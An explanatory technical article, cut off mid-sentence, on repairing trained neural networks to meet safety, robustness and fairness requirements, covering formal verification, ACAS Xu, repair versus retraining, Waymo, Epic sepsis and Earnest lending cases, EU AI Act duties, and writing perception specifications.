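# Repairing neural networks for driving, healthcare and credit under strict safety, robustness and fairness requirements

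## What neural-network repair is

Neural-network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it stops breaking a stated requirement, while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. Engineers use it when a model that mostly works fails in a way they can describe. For example, a driving system's camera model might misread stop signs in fog, a diagnostic model might miss a disease in one group of patients, or a credit model might give different answers to two applicants who differ only in sex. Much of the work comes from software engineering and from formal verification, which proves facts about programs. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) collected 36 repair methods, 72% of which appeared in the conferences and journals of those two fields. It tested 16 of them and found that they work better on small models than on large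 ones, so a result on a small benchmark network shouldn't be taken as evidence about a deployed product.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each node in a layer takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In a classifier, the last layer holds one score for each possible answer, and the network's output is the answer with the best score. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in many small steps until the scores fit a large set of examples.

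Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy network small enough to write out. For inputs from 0 to 2 it computes

N(x) = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

so N(0.5) = −0.5 and N(1.5) = −1. Suppose the output at 1.5 is wrong, and someone doubles the weight on x inside the second ReLU, which becomes max(0, 2x − 1). The output at 1.5 rises from −1 to 0.5. But that ReLU now switches on at 0.5 instead of at 1, so the output at 0.75 has moved as well, from −0.75 to −0.25, although nobody had complained about 0.75.

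In an ordinary program, a wrong answer in a special case often traces back to the line of code that handles that case. A neural network has no such line to edit, because every input passes through the same weights. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, has more than 700,000 of them. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software repair, which deals with logical inconsistencies, from network repair, which works on numbers that carry no readable logic. The training code can have bugs too, but You and colleagues class fixing it as program repair and reserve "model repair" for changes to the weights.

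### Writing the requirement down

A repair needs an exact statement of correct behaviour. A property specification provides this as a set of inputs and a constraint that the model's outputs must meet on all of them. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a box as the input set, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and a list of linear inequalities that must all hold as the output constraint. One such inequality is "the score for STOP is at least the score for YIELD". With ten classes, it takes nine of these inequalities to give STOP the highest score.

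Pointwise repair must make the model correct on a finite list of inputs. For the toy network, a pointwise specification could be

−1 ≤ N(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ N(1.5) ≤ 0

and the original network breaks both halves. Region repair must make the model correct on every point of an infinite set, for example

−0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5

A counterexample is an input in the specified set for which the model's output violates the constraint. Here x = 1 is a counterexample because N(1) = −1, and so is every other x in the interval above 0.8.

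A repair that meets the requirement at a few points can still violate it elsewhere in the region. Multiplying the second ReLU by 1.6 makes the toy network output −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −0.7 at x = 1.5, both inside the allowed band, but the output at x = 1 is still −1, which is outside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead lower the weight on x in the first ReLU from 1 to 0.8. The outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 become −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, and because the function is linear between those points, the whole interval is now inside the band.

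### ACAS Xu, where the rules can be exact

The standard example of a real specification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises which way to turn. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied an early prototype in which 45 networks, less than 3 MB in total, replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers: the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

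Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks and checked them. Three are below, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

| Rule | Input set | Output constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: turn strong right | Distance 250 to 400; angle 0.2 to 0.4; heading −π to −π + 0.005; own speed 100 to 400; intruder speed 0 to 400 | Strong right has the lowest score | Proved on the one network checked |
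| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: clear, or stay with weak left | Distance 0 to 60,760; angle −π to −0.75π; heading −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1,200 | Clear or weak left has the lowest score | Counterexample on the one network checked |
| Intruder distant and much slower: clear is never the worst choice | Distance at least 55,947.691; own speed at least 1,145; intruder speed at most 60 | Clear does not have the highest score | Counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks |

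The counterexample to the weak-left rule confirmed a real fault, a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The rule is also hard for a repair tool to handle, because "clear or weak left" requires either of two constraints to hold rather than both. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided this problem by requiring, at each point, whichever of the two advisories the faulty network already scored better, which is stricter than the rule.

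The 35 failures on the distant-intruder rule turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a turn can persist even when the intruder is far away. The specification was at fault, and a repair tool would have altered 35 networks to satisfy an unnecessary rule, even though all its guarantees would have been true.

### The repair problem

Sun and colleagues state the problem as two conditions. Let f be the original network and f′ the changed one, let V measure how badly a network breaks the property (for instance, the share of attack inputs that still fool it), and let Acc be accuracy on ordinary data. The repair has to find an f′ with

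V(f′) ≤ τ

Acc(f′) ≥ Acc(f) − ε

where τ is the most violation anyone will tolerate and ε the largest acceptable fall in accuracy. If f scores 94% and ε is one percentage point, f′ must score at least 93%. When the requirement is a region specification and the user wants a guarantee, the first condition becomes absolute: the output constraint holds for f′ at every point of the input set.

Without the accuracy condition, the problem is trivial, because a network that outputs "strong right" for every input satisfies the first rule in the table. The property condition is also necessary, because the unchanged network already meets the accuracy condition.

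Even together, the two conditions can miss regressions, because accuracy is an average. A regression is an input that the model handled correctly before the repair and handles wrongly after it. Suppose the old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right, and a repair fixes 190 errors and creates 190 new ones. Accuracy stays at 95%, so the second condition holds with ε set to zero. You et al. measure regressions as a share of the cases that used to be right, here 2.0%. The negative flip rate divides by all test inputs and comes to 1.9%. The new errors can do more harm than the old ones. In You et al.'s clinical example, doctors used to the previous model don't know the updated one's faults and misdiagnose because they rely on past experience.

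The repair set is the collection of failing inputs or regions that a method is given to fix. In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur used up to 100 lines, each running from a clean image of a handwritten digit to the same digit under fog and including every intermediate amount of fog. Because success on the repair set shows little by itself, they held out two other sets, one of similar failures to see whether the fix carried over and one of ordinary inputs to see what it broke. You et al. point to earlier studies that instead used part of the test data for the repair itself.

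### Testing, verification and retraining

Testing and verification check a network without changing its weights. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and records the failures. Developers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because a continuous function can still go wrong between the tested points. Verification tries either to prove that a specification holds for every input in a set or to find a counterexample. Sometimes it does neither, as when their verifier ran out of time on a rule that large vertical separation should never lead to a strong turn. Verification tools now have common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications, and a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in the 2025 round, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The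 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, state the difference between verification and repair in logical terms. Verification means deciding whether, for all inputs x in the set, the network with its present weights meets the constraint. Repair means deciding whether there exist weights w such that, for all x, the network with weights w meets it. The added "there exist" makes repair harder to solve. Running the network once is enough to check a claimed counterexample, but checking a claimed repair of a region requires solving a verification problem. Verification is already NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

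Cohen and Stricman place repair one level higher than verification on the usual scale of difficulty. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, suggests that even this may be too low. In verification, the weights are constants that multiply unknown inputs. In repair, the weights are unknown too, so the problem is no longer one of linear arithmetic. His classification of repair is only an initial one, but it fits the practice of tool builders, who usually keep the problem manageable by changing one layer or a small number of weights. Wurm also asks whether a network that failed certification can be patched without invalidating the rest of its safety case, which is another reason to prefer small patches.

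Retraining repeats the training with the failing inputs added to the original data. Fine-tuning continues from the existing weights on a smaller set collected after the failures were discovered. Both overlap with repair, and several of the methods that You and colleagues count as model fixing are forms of one or the other. Plain retraining has no acceptance condition. It fits the examples but doesn't check whether the network follows the rule on other inputs. It may also be impossible in practice, because the original data can be private medical records, or lost, or deleted under a privacy rule.

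Sotoudeh and Thakur compared fine-tuning with a guaranteed repair on the ACAS Xu network that violates the weak-left rule. Fine-tuning corrected 5,250 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the repair set, slightly more than the guaranteed repair's 5,176. But it introduced errors on 650 of another 5,466 points that the original network had got right, while the guaranteed repair introduced none. Fine-tuning also increased errors on the sampled points it was supposed to fix, from 3 to 181. The comparison is limited because the guarantee covered only ten flat slices through the rule's five-dimensional input set, and because fine-tuning depends heavily on settings that the experimenters chose after a small manual search.

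### Provable and heuristic repair

Provable repair returns a model with a mathematical guarantee that it meets the specification. Some provable methods can also show that no repair exists within the changes they allow, which gradient steps cannot do. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool showed this for every layer of the ACAS Xu network except the last. The guarantee covers only the specified set, and obtaining it can take a lot of time and memory. Ma and colleagues report that one earlier method needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to repair a region with 16 input dimensions.

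Heuristic repair changes a network's weights by search or gradient steps, then tests the result. It often begins with fault localisation, which means choosing which layers, neurons or weights to change. These methods can handle more complex models, but the repaired network may still violate the property, and testing sampled points cannot prove that the property holds throughout a region.

### Why images, patient records and loan files are harder

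The ACAS Xu rules can be exact because the inputs are five physical quantities and a lookup table of correct advice already existed. Camera images have no such table and many more inputs; even the small images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. No set of limits on pixel values picks out the images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers therefore start from a picture whose label they know and specify a set of images around it, such as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than δ, or every image along a line of increasing fog. The specification, and therefore any guarantee, does not cover a pedestrian who resembles none of the chosen pictures.

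Patient records are more like ACAS Xu's inputs, since blood pressure and age have units and sensible ranges, but there is no table of correct outputs like the one for ACAS Xu. For most combinations of values, nobody knows for certain what the right output is, so a rule covering a whole region of values has to rest on clinical judgement.

Loan files have few columns, but the natural fairness requirement compares applicants with each other. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) associates each applicant x with a set S(x) of similar people and pushes the model towards the same output on all of them. To check this rule for every possible applicant, not just those on file, the verifier in effect has to compare two copies of the network. Katz and colleagues tried that for a related property, stability under small changes anywhere in the input space,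 and succeeded only on small networks. In theory the comparison need not be harder than an ordinary check. Wurm shows that verifying one version of fairness, in which changing the protected attribute must not change the decision, has the same worst-case difficulty as checking that an output stays within limits. However, a solver cannot determine who belongs in S(x), or whether a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity is a legitimate difference between two applicants.

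## Deciding whether a failure calls for repair

Strict requirements concern particular behaviours. A driving system must not miss a pedestrian, a diagnostic model must not miss a cancer, and a lender must not refuse an applicant because of her sex. The tolerated level of violation (τ in the repair problem above) is close to zero for these behaviours, and a model that exceeds it fails the requirement even if its average score is good.

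An average may not reveal the breach. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier that gets 96.5% of ordinary images right but only 20% of foggy ones. If 1% of test images were foggy, overall accuracy would still be 95.7%.

Such a failure may not call for repairing the network. The fault may lie outside the weights, and even if it lies in them, a company can instead retrain the model, add a safeguard, restrict its use or withdraw it.

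### Three failures and what followed

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The vehicles stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but moved off too early because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for getting out of the way was older, but the fault appeared only when a routine update, released on 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.

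Waymo sent a fix to the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, staying still for an active school bus takes priority over clearing the way. Waymo gave no detail about the models involved, so it is unclear whether any network's weights changed.

The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still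 out.

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its vehicles had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Even if that figure is right, it covers crashes across all driving and doesn't measure whether the cars stop for school buses with their stop arms out.

The clinical case involves no neural network, but it is unusually well documented. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then tested it, most prominently at the University of Michigan in 2021, and found it weaker than Epic had reported. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. This standard measure is the probability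 that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. One possible reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

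Epic replaced the model instead of editing it. The first version was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of the inputs, and the 2022 version combines many decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Each system had first fine-tuned the new version on its own records. Across the four systems, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But hospitals could keep the old version, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

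The same study shows how badly accuracy can mislead. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of those, the new model flags about 25 of the 41, along with about 163 patients who don't have sepsis. Its accuracy is therefore about 82%, lower than the 96% that a model would score if it never raised an alert.

The credit case ended in a settlement, so no court tested its allegations. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral factor burdens one group more than others. The factor was the average default rate on loans linked to an applicant's college,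 which the office said made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. A test that changes only an applicant's recorded race would miss this, because the college stays the same. The office also alleged that Earnest used a "knockout rule" to automatically refuse some applicants because of their immigration status.

Earnest agreed to drop the default-rate variable and the knockout rule, write policies for lawful use of AI and report regularly to the office. A lender can just delete a rule, but removing a variable from a trained model is harder because the other weights were fitted with that variable present. The lender can retrain the model without the variable or feed in the same value for everyone. The announcement doesn't specify which Earnest did. The office described the models only as "algorithmic", so they may not be neural networks.

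### What the EU AI Act requires

All three failures happened in the United States. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe mechanisms can help with this.

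Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", so a provider still has to write the exact requirement and defend it. If a model learned from unrepresentative records, changing its weights to repair its outputs does not change those records, so the provider may still be in breach of the data duty.

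The duties reach two of the three sectors directly:

- Credit models are high-risk when they assess the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for fraud detection. The duties apply from 2 December 2027.
- Clinical models are high-risk when they are medical devices, or safety components of them, that need an independent body's assessment under device law. The duties apply from 2 August 2028.
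- Vehicles come under the EU's separate approval law. The Act's accuracy and data duties don't bind them directly, but the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes approval rules for AI safety components.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the first two dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Once the duties apply, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act lets the provider choose between retraining and repair.

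### Repair and its alternatives

| Response | Speed | Data needed | Side effects | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Days or weeks for a large image model, much less for a small loan model | The original training data plus new examples | Any output may change | Gaps or bias in the training data |
| Repair | Often quick on small networks; a proof over a large region can take hours | A repair set, an exact requirement and usually examples of behaviour to keep | Regressions outside any region covered by a proof | A narrow fault in the weights that someone can specify |
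| Changed decision threshold | Immediate once checked | Recent cases with known outcomes from the place of use | Fewer missed cases mean more false alarms, and the reverse | Good ranking with a badly placed cut-off |
| Runtime guard | Quick if the rule is simple | A reliable signal to trigger it | Needless interventions, and no protection when the signal is wrong | An action that is clearly forbidden in a recognisable situation |
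| Narrower permitted use | Immediate | Enough incident records to see where failures occur | Some people lose the service | Failures tied to known places, times or groups |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Evidence of serious failure | Users lose whatever the model did well | Severe failures with unknown causes or limits |

Thresholds have to be set locally. Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Atlanta, to catch 60% of sepsis cases. If a hospital like Michigan's used Emory's cut-off, it would miss many more patients. Changing the threshold also doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it cannot fix a model that ranks them poorly.

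For the school buses, a runtime guard could prevent a car that has stopped for an active bus from moving until the signals are off. The rule is simple, but applying it requires knowing whether the signals are active. On 12 January the person who was asked got this wrong, and a guard relying on that answer would have let the car go. Guards can also address something other than the most important problem. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first, which spares staff some interruptions but finds none of the missed patients.

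Restricting a system's use can limit harm until a lasting fix is ready. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). If Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, withdrawing the whole fleet could increase injuries elsewhere. Restricting the cars near schools for a few hours is much less likely to do so. Waymo has accepted temporary measures in other cases. When it recalled its software in May 2026 because cars might not stop for flooded lanes, every affected vehicle had already received an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

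Repair makes sense only after someone has located the fault. In a July 2026 recall, Waymo said that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Repairing a perception network could help only with the failure to recognise the zone.

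### The case against retraining

Papers on repair usually begin with the drawbacks of retraining, one of which is that the original data may be unavailable. This is an obstacle for a hospital that bought a model trained on other hospitals' patients, and some repair methods are built for it. I-REPAIR, one of the 16 methods that You and colleagues tested, works without the training set and with only a few samples. But a hospital without the original data may still have its own data. The four health systems in the sepsis study fine-tuned the new model on their own past patients. The obstacle is also weaker for a company like Waymo, which owns all the affected vehicles and monitors them on the road.

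If an outside supplier releases a model's weights but not its training data, the customer can repair the model but cannot repeat its training. If the supplier also withholds the weights, the customer can do neither, and must either rely on thresholds, guards and restrictions or persuade the supplier to act.

The cost of retraining depends heavily on the model. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote in 2021 that training SqueezeNet took days or weeks, though hardware has improved since. A loan model with a few dozen columns is cheap to retrain. Repair should save the most on very large networks, but a study by You and colleagues found that published repair methods work least well on them. Whether the company retrains or repairs the model, it still has to pay for testing the changed version.

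The risk of new errors is the strongest of the four reasons, and Waymo's August release shows that it is real. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that retraining can also fail to fix the errors it targets, though its authors developed a competing method. But repair can also introduce errors, at least on inputs that no proof covers, so the risk is a stronger argument for small, well-tested changes than for repair itself.

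Some failures call for more data. One researcher interviewed by Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, had a model that was poor at identifying names associated with one ethnicity. The researcher found datasets with many more such names and retrained the model. The model had hardly seen such names before, so adding data suited the problem better than editing a few weights.

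### Why practitioners rarely use published methods

The main objection to repair comes from the people who would have to use it. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers about testing models that keep changing. A later comparison of repair methods with the same lead author cites those interviews as evidence that industry doesn't adopt published methods, and gives two reasons.

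Developers don't trust the reported results for repair methods because researchers tested them on different datasets and under different, sometimes non-standard, conditions. They also worry that the methods improve accuracy at the expense of robustness, fairness and consistency with the previous model. The comparison largely supports this second concern, since no method was best at fixing errors and also preserved all those properties.

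Twenty-two interviews cannot establish how common repair is across industry. Where repair is absent, the reason may be unfamiliarity with the methods as well as distrust. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners in companies and public organisations to decide whether a hypothetical image model was ready for use. Most didn't know the research on debugging such models. Better experiments would not fix that, though they might persuade practitioners who distrust a method.

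Zohra and Johnson interviewed only four people, all academic researchers. One was sceptical of all-in-one tools, arguing that they have to make more assumptions, so one of those assumptions will fail sooner. The interviewees also reported that many apparent model faults came from badly formatted input, for which repairing the weights would be the wrong response.

Repair has been tested in industrial trials. The 2025 experience report describes the repair of a model built from a company's car images, using a simplified version of NeuRecover, which changes only a small number of weights. The trial shows that repair can be tried on company data, but the method's own developers ran it, so it isn't evidence that companies have adopted repair. None of the three failures above is known to have led to a published repair method. For now, a team proposing repair should have to show that it beats retraining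 on the failure at hand.

### A decision procedure for the school-bus failure

1. Check that the requirement is right. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. Human drivers break this law too, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. That bears on how Waymo compares with other drivers, but it is no reason to relax the rule as engineers could for distant intruders in ACAS Xu.

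2. Limit the harm before the cause is certain. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final investigation report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault in its recall, but a single one could kill a child, and the district was asking for a restriction of only a few hours on school days. Accepting it would have been the better choice.

3. Find out which part failed. In the autumn, the software wrongly judged that the car was in the way and gave too much priority to moving. In the January incident the car had stopped, and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. No repair of a perception network would have corrected that answer.

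4. Choose the smallest change that addresses the cause. If engineers wrote the priority between stopping and moving as a rule, they can edit the rule. If the fault lies in a learned predictor, Waymo can probably retrain it, and repair becomes attractive when the failing situations are few and the rest of the predictor's behaviour must stay the same. For the remote assistant's mistake, Waymo could require a second person to confirm before the car moves.

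5. Decide in advance what counts as success, and keep the restriction until the system achieves it. Waymo validated its November fix before release, but violations followed, including one on 25 March 2026 that Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported. Each new violation should send the team back to the third step, because its cause may be different from the one they have already fixed.

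## Writing the requirement for a driving perception model

A perception network takes camera images and outputs labels and positions for the objects around the car. The rest of the driving software uses those outputs to decide when to brake. Engineers want to prevent collisions, but a repair tool works only with the network's inputs and outputs, so they have to express that goal as a set of inputs and a constraint on the outputs.

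### From a hazard to a property

The table follows one hazard through five steps, using invented numbers. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

| Step | A pedestrian at dusk |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian because it brakes too late or not at all |
| Operational design domain | City streets at up to 50 km/h, wet or dry, from full daylight to dusk |
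| Required perception performance | Detect a pedestrian in the car's path within three frames of their coming within 35 metres |
| Input set | Images of pedestrians at that distance, over the range of brightness at dusk |
| Output constraint | "Pedestrian" has the highest score, by a set margin |

The 35 metres come from the stopping distance:

stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, so that three frames last 0.3 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.2. If a wet road allows a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car covers 6.9 metres before braking and 24.1 while braking. That makes 31 metres, with 4 to spare.

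Choosing the input set is the hardest step because "a pedestrian at 35 metres" describes a street scene, but the network receives only pixels.

### What the standards and the UN rules require

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A typical case is a network that works as built but misses someone in a dark coat at dusk. In the standard's terms, the network's weakness is a functional insufficiency and the poor light is a triggering condition. Manufacturers have to search for such conditions, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and gather evidence that dangerous scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of yet, are rare enough.

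ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the same approach to AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and support the result with a structured argument.

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It has two parallel texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case (a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough), monitoring after release, and validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, while UN Regulation 185 governs the approval of passenger vehicles, goods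 vehicles and some light four-wheelers.

None of these documents gives a formula that a network must satisfy, which is reasonable because the rules have to cover many designs. The manufacturer therefore has to write the formula and defend every number in it. A proof that the network satisfies the formula can then be one piece of evidence in the safety case.

### One missed pedestrian and three specifications

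Suppose the network receives a colour crop x₀ of 64 by 64 pixels and scores four classes: pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and background. The crop consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, each from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). For any crop x, P(x) is the pedestrian score and S_k(x) is the score of another class k. If x₀ shows a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk and the network outputs 1.2 for pedestrian and 2.0 for background, it misses the person.

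The pointwise property is

P(x₀) − S_k(x₀) ≥ 0.5 for k = cyclist, vehicle and background

and the network breaks the background inequality, because 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8.

The 0.5 is a margin. Without it, a repair could leave two scores almost equal, and rounding could then decide the answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that different programs compute slightly different outputs from the same network, so the organisers reran every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of the software. They put counterexamples that met the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class.

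Correcting this one crop may not help a few minutes later, when the light has changed. A brightness property covers a range of shifts. Writing **1** for an image in which every number is 1, it is

P(x₀ + b·**1**) − S_k(x₀ + b·**1**) ≥ 0.5 for every b from −0.15 to 0.15

and for the same three classes. All 12,288 numbers rise or fall together as b changes, so this infinite set of images is a line segment. Along it, the margin of a ReLU network is a function of one variable made of straight pieces. A verifier can find the points where the pieces meet and check the margin there and at the two ends. If it is large enough at all of them, it is large enough everywhere between.

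Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so software clips them. Each pixel value then stops changing at its own value of b, and the segment becomes a path with bends. The path is still one-dimensional, and the same method works but has more pieces to handle.

The most common property in research instead lets every number change independently by up to δ:

P(x) − S_k(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x whose numbers each lie within δ of those in x₀

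This set is a box with 12,288 dimensions and 2 to the power of 12,288 corners, too many for any verifier to check one by one. Most verifiers use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the outputs, layer by layer, for the whole box at once. Because these limits are often loose, the property may still be true even if the lower limit on the margin is below 0.5. The verifier then has to split the problem into smaller parts and try again.

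One set of networks in the 2026 competition shows how little change a proof can cover, even though their developer trained them specifically to make proofs easier. On TinyImageNet, which has 64 by 64 colour images in 200 classes, one network classified 41.2% of test images correctly. For only 27.8% could a leading verifier prove that the answer stayed correct when each colour value changed by up to 1/255. The verifier ran out of time on 2.4%, so most of the gap between the two figures consists of images with a real counterexample. The brightness range in the dusk example is 38 times as wide as the range tested here.

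A large box can also be the wrong requirement. Suppose the coat has brightness 0.20 and the road behind it 0.28. With δ = 0.04, the box includes an image in which both are 0.24, so the pedestrian is invisible. The property would require the network to detect a person in a picture of an empty road, and a repair that achieved this could make a car brake when no one is there. The brightness segment avoids this problem because the difference between coat and road stays at 0.08.

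The brightness property has a weakness too. It models dimming as subtracting the same amount from every pixel, but fading light is closer to multiplying every pixel by a number below 1, which also reduces contrast. This multiplication is easy to specify, since the images g·x₀ for g from 0.5 to 1 also form a line segment. The camera adds noise as well, which is harder to specify.

All three properties specify the correct class, which many published properties do not. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines local robustness as giving an altered image the same class as the original, so a network that answers "background" at every brightness meets the definition.

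### Fog, boxes, frames and costs

Engineers can write fog as a mixture of the clear image and a foggy copy:

x(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x_fog, for every t from 0 to 1

with the same output constraint as before. Replacing x_fog with a blurred copy gives a blur property. Both sets are line segments, so both are as convenient to check as brightness, but they are only rough imitations. Mixing a sharp picture with a blurred one produces a sharp outline inside a halo, which a moving camera doesn't. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic version needs the distance to every pixel and follows a curve. Ma and colleagues also count rain as a natural corruption that repair should handle. Rain fits a single line even less well, because the drops fall in different places in every image.

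A detector must also put a box in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the predicted box B shares with the true box B* divided by the area that the two cover together:

area(B ∩ B*) / area(B ∪ B*) ≥ 0.5

If the true box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, a box of the same size shifted 5 pixels to one side overlaps it by 750 pixels. Together the two boxes cover 1,250 pixels, so the ratio is 0.6, which passes. Ratios don't fit the linear inequalities that most tools expect, so limiting each edge is simpler, for instance to within 4 pixels of its true position. If the car estimates distance from the point where the feet meet the road, the bottom edge needs the tightest limit.

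Missed detections are harder to express because a detector outputs many candidate boxes and any of them may be the right one:

for every x in the set, some box j has class "pedestrian", confidence at least τ and sufficient overlap with B*

The word "some" makes this a choice between constraints, which also made the weak-left rule of ACAS Xu difficult for repair tools. The 2025 and 2026 competitions both included a property of this kind. Its proposers took YOLOv2, an object detector, and replaced its main part with a much smaller network. The resulting model takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each of 169 grid cells, or 845 boxes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any allowed change to the image.

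A detector that reported objects everywhere would satisfy that property, but it would make the car brake repeatedly for no reason. A second property has to limit false detections, for example by requiring every confidence to stay below τ on images of empty road.

Video adds consistency across frames. If p(x) is the highest confidence that the detector gives any pedestrian box in frame x, a limit on flicker is

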